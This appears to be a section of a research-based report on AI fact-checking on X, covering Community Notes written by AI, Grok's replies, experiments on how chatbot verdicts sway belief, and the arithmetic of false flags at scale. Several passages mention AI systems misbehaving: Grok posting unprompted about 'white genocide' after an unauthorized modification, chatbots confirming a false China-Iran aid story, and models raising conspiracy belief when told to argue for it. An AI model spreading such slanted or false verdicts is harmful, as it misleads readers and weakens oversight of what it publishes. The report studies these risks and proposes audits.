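In Li and Bakker's 108,169 ratings, the AI notes' advantage over human notes also varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher, and the gap was almost the same for left-leaning raters. Right-leaning raters scored AI notes only about 0.01 higher. Raters praised the sources and neutral language of AI notes more often than those of human notes. They also complained more often that AI notes were unnecessary, often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Among raters who criticised a note, 24.0% called AI notes incorrect and 22.6% called human notes incorrect, which is not a significant difference.

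These ratings measure how helpful people find the notes, which depends only partly on accuracy. The AI notes most often cited Reuters, Wikipedia and Instagram. People most often cited other posts on X, which appeared in 18.7% of their notes. No government site or dataset is among the ten most-cited sites for either group. A post can be a primary source for what someone said, but not for a figure such as the unemployment rate. A note writer could therefore earn good ratings on X without consulting an official record.

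AI writers have quickly become the main source of displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that SpaceXAI's Community Writer produced 52% of them in June 2026. It uses Grok models, including one that SpaceXAI trained on what volunteers had found helpful. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI. AI has also increased the supply of notes, since the number displayed each day rose 86% in the year after X allowed AI writers.

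Even so, most questionable posts never get a displayed note. Wack and Warren's final sample contained 29,294 posts that at least one user had asked Grok about, and 3.3% of them had a displayed note. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard examined false election claims and found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

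Community Notes also can't reassure people who doubt an accurate post, because X doesn't display the notes volunteers write to confirm that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% against 50.0%). When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. This suggests that people often doubt accurate posts, though the share rests on Grok's own judgement.

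### Do people believe the replies?

In an early experiment, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true political headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, some could choose whether to see them, some saw human fact-checks and some saw none. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines but labelled only 15% of the true ones as true. Its fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines that it wrongly labelled false, and raised belief in false headlines when its verdict was uncertain.

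The model was an old version of ChatGPT without web search, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems. The finding that people follow a model's mistakes has held up better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Participants rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that could search the web, and rated them again. The table shows the average change in trust.

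| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The researchers instructed the chatbot to cite at least three sources, and it nearly always did, but its wrong verdicts still changed people's minds. On true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't assign the errors at random, and the headlines the chatbot got wrong may have been unusually confusing.

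He and colleagues gave one version of the chatbot left-leaning sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. Both versions changed the minds of liberals and conservatives. Political distance mattered mainly when a true headline favoured the other side. In those cases, a correct verdict raised trust less if participants also saw the chatbot as politically distant. When participants could choose a version, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

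People's reactions to a fact-check can also depend on which chatbot is named as its author. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers named Grok as the author of its fact-checks, Democrats and Republicans reacted to them differently, but this did not happen when the researchers named Perplexity.

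Longer conversations can change firmer beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then generated counterarguments to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. In a follow-up, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person.

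He et al. cite a preliminary 2026 study by Costello et al. in which language models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it. The benefit of the earlier dialogues therefore depended on what the researchers had told the model to argue. These dialogues also took several minutes with a willing participant, so they provide little evidence about what a two-sentence reply on X can do.

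An AI label doesn't seem to weaken a fact-check much. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants. Fact-checks still improved participants' judgements when they knew that AI had helped produce them. *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* (Hegemann) tested 1,450 Republicans in a simulated social media feed. Fact-checks reduced their engagement with misinformation, especially when AI did the checking, according to an article on the LSE USAPP blog (2025).

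No published experiment appears to have compared a verdict that cites a primary source with the same verdict citing a news story. The closest evidence is about explanations. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared fact-checks that gave evidence, ones that pointed to features of the post, and ones with no explanation. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the 291 participants trusted AI more to spot warning signs in a post and people more to piece together evidence. In another experiment by Costello and colleagues, dialogues about conspiracy theories stopped working when the model had to argue without facts. Evidence seems to help persuade people, but that doesn't show that they check it or care where it comes from.

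A better experiment would vary both the source and whether the verdict is right. This would test whether a link to an official table protects readers by helping them accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones, or only makes the system more persuasive by leading them to accept both more readily.

### The arithmetic of scale

A small error rate can produce many wrong replies when most posts are true. If a program scans 10,000 posts, of which 10% are false, and judges both true and false posts correctly 90% of the time, it will flag 900 true posts as false, along with 900 posts that are actually false.

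| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True posts | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All posts | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

The program flags 1,800 posts, and half of those flags are wrong. Only 10% of the true posts receive a wrong flag, but there are nine times as many true posts as false ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of posts is false, and the program recognises a share $s$ of false posts and a share $t$ of true ones, then

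$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-t)}.$$

The next table applies the formula to other invented cases, again with 10,000 posts.

| False posts | Accuracy on both kinds | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

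The last row resembles what happens when users summon a chatbot, since Grok judged about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample false. The same program is therefore much more reliable when it answers people who already doubt a post than when it checks every post on a platform. X's feeds for AI writers have a similar effect, because they contain only posts that somebody has questioned.

Accuracy can also differ between false and true claims. In the GPT-5.4 test on PolitiFact claims, the model correctly classified 91% of the false claims but only 66% of the true ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 posts were false, a program would flag 910 false posts and 3,060 true ones, so 77% of its flags would be wrong. Ordinary true posts are probably easier to classify than the true claims PolitiFact chooses to check, so the actual share of wrong flags might be lower.

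Human review can remove many of the wrong flags. If reviewers approve 90% of the right flags and 10% of the wrong ones among the 1,800 in the first example, they publish 810 right flags and 90 wrong ones, so 90% of the published flags are right. If they instead find the program's text convincing and approve half of the wrong flags, they publish 450 wrong ones, and only 64% of the published flags are right. Reviewers therefore need to check the evidence themselves, which would take 150 hours at five minutes a flag.

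### One mistake repeated everywhere

A single system tends to repeat the same mistake, while different fact-checkers make different ones. Suppose 500 posts repeat a rumour, and any checker has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If 500 people each check one post independently, about 50 will get it wrong, and readers can compare their answers with the other 450. If one program reaches a single verdict and posts it 500 times, there is a 10% chance that all 500 replies are wrong. The average number of errors is 50 either way, but when the program is wrong, none of its replies contradicts the error.

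Checking an answer with a second system helps less if both systems retrieve the same pages. In June 2025 a false story spread that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard found that the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity had confirmed the story, and that six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it. Someone who asked Grok and then Perplexity would have seen the false story confirmed twice.

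Fact-checking systems can also use each other's output. Li and Bakker found links to Grok's answers in 2.6% of human-written notes, so a mistake by Grok could become the source for a human correction. SpaceXAI runs both Grok and the platform. Questions to Grok help choose which posts get notes, and Grok models write many of those notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. DiResta, who studies election rumours and built her own note writer before the midterms, also points out that X's owner, Elon Musk, frequently spreads election conspiracy theories.

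A company can introduce a slant by accident or on purpose. In 2025 Grok began posting unprompted about "white genocide" in South Africa, which its developer blamed on an "unauthorized modification", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. That was easy to notice because the posts were off topic. A change that made the system slightly stricter with one party's claims would be much harder to detect from individual replies. Outsiders could look for such a change by submitting matched claims about both parties after every update and publishing the results.

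### Should a person approve each reply?

The main argument against requiring approval is delay. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared, so a correction loses much of its value if it arrives after most people have seen the post. Approval also limits coverage. Grok answered about 30 questions for every post in the sample that had a displayed note.

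Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, argues for letting AI do most of the fact-checking. He ran his own fact-checking agent overnight on 82 photos from X and judged the results far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do, though many of them drew on earlier fact-checks. But he read all 82 in the morning, so his example supports using AI for research more than publishing its results without review.

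Relying on volunteers to approve notes also has problems. X requires agreement between people with different views, which protects against one-sided notes but can block accurate ones. If most supporters of a candidate reject an official vote count, a note citing it may never qualify. Volunteers are also scarce. R Street Institute calculates that a displayed note took 304 ratings if AI wrote it and 908 if a person did, and most notes never collected enough ratings for a decision. Grok may be making the shortage worse. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings declined in the three months after Grok's launch. The researchers compared these figures with a projection of the earlier trend, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

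A proposed note can do damage before anyone approves it. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that wrongly challenged MSNBC's video of a "No Kings" protest in October 2025. People shared screenshots of the note before volunteers had finished rating it, and the network faced accusations of manipulation.

The case for human approval is strongest when everyone who sees a post will also see the reply. A wrong label may damage the credibility of the post's author, and most readers won't open the label's sources. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes that both people and AI write notes but only people decide which ones to show, and X adopted this arrangement. A private answer to someone who asked is less risky. A system can reasonably send one without approval if the answer links to the relevant passage and gives no verdict when the evidence is too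 weak.

People don't have to approve every reply, because many posts repeat the same claim. If 1,000 false posts contain only 50 different claims, fact-checkers could approve 50 verdicts and let software match them to the posts. The software should send a post to a fact-checker if the place, date or number differs from the approved claim. It should also record where it used each verdict, so that fact-checkers can correct all the copies at once if the verdict turns out to be wrong.
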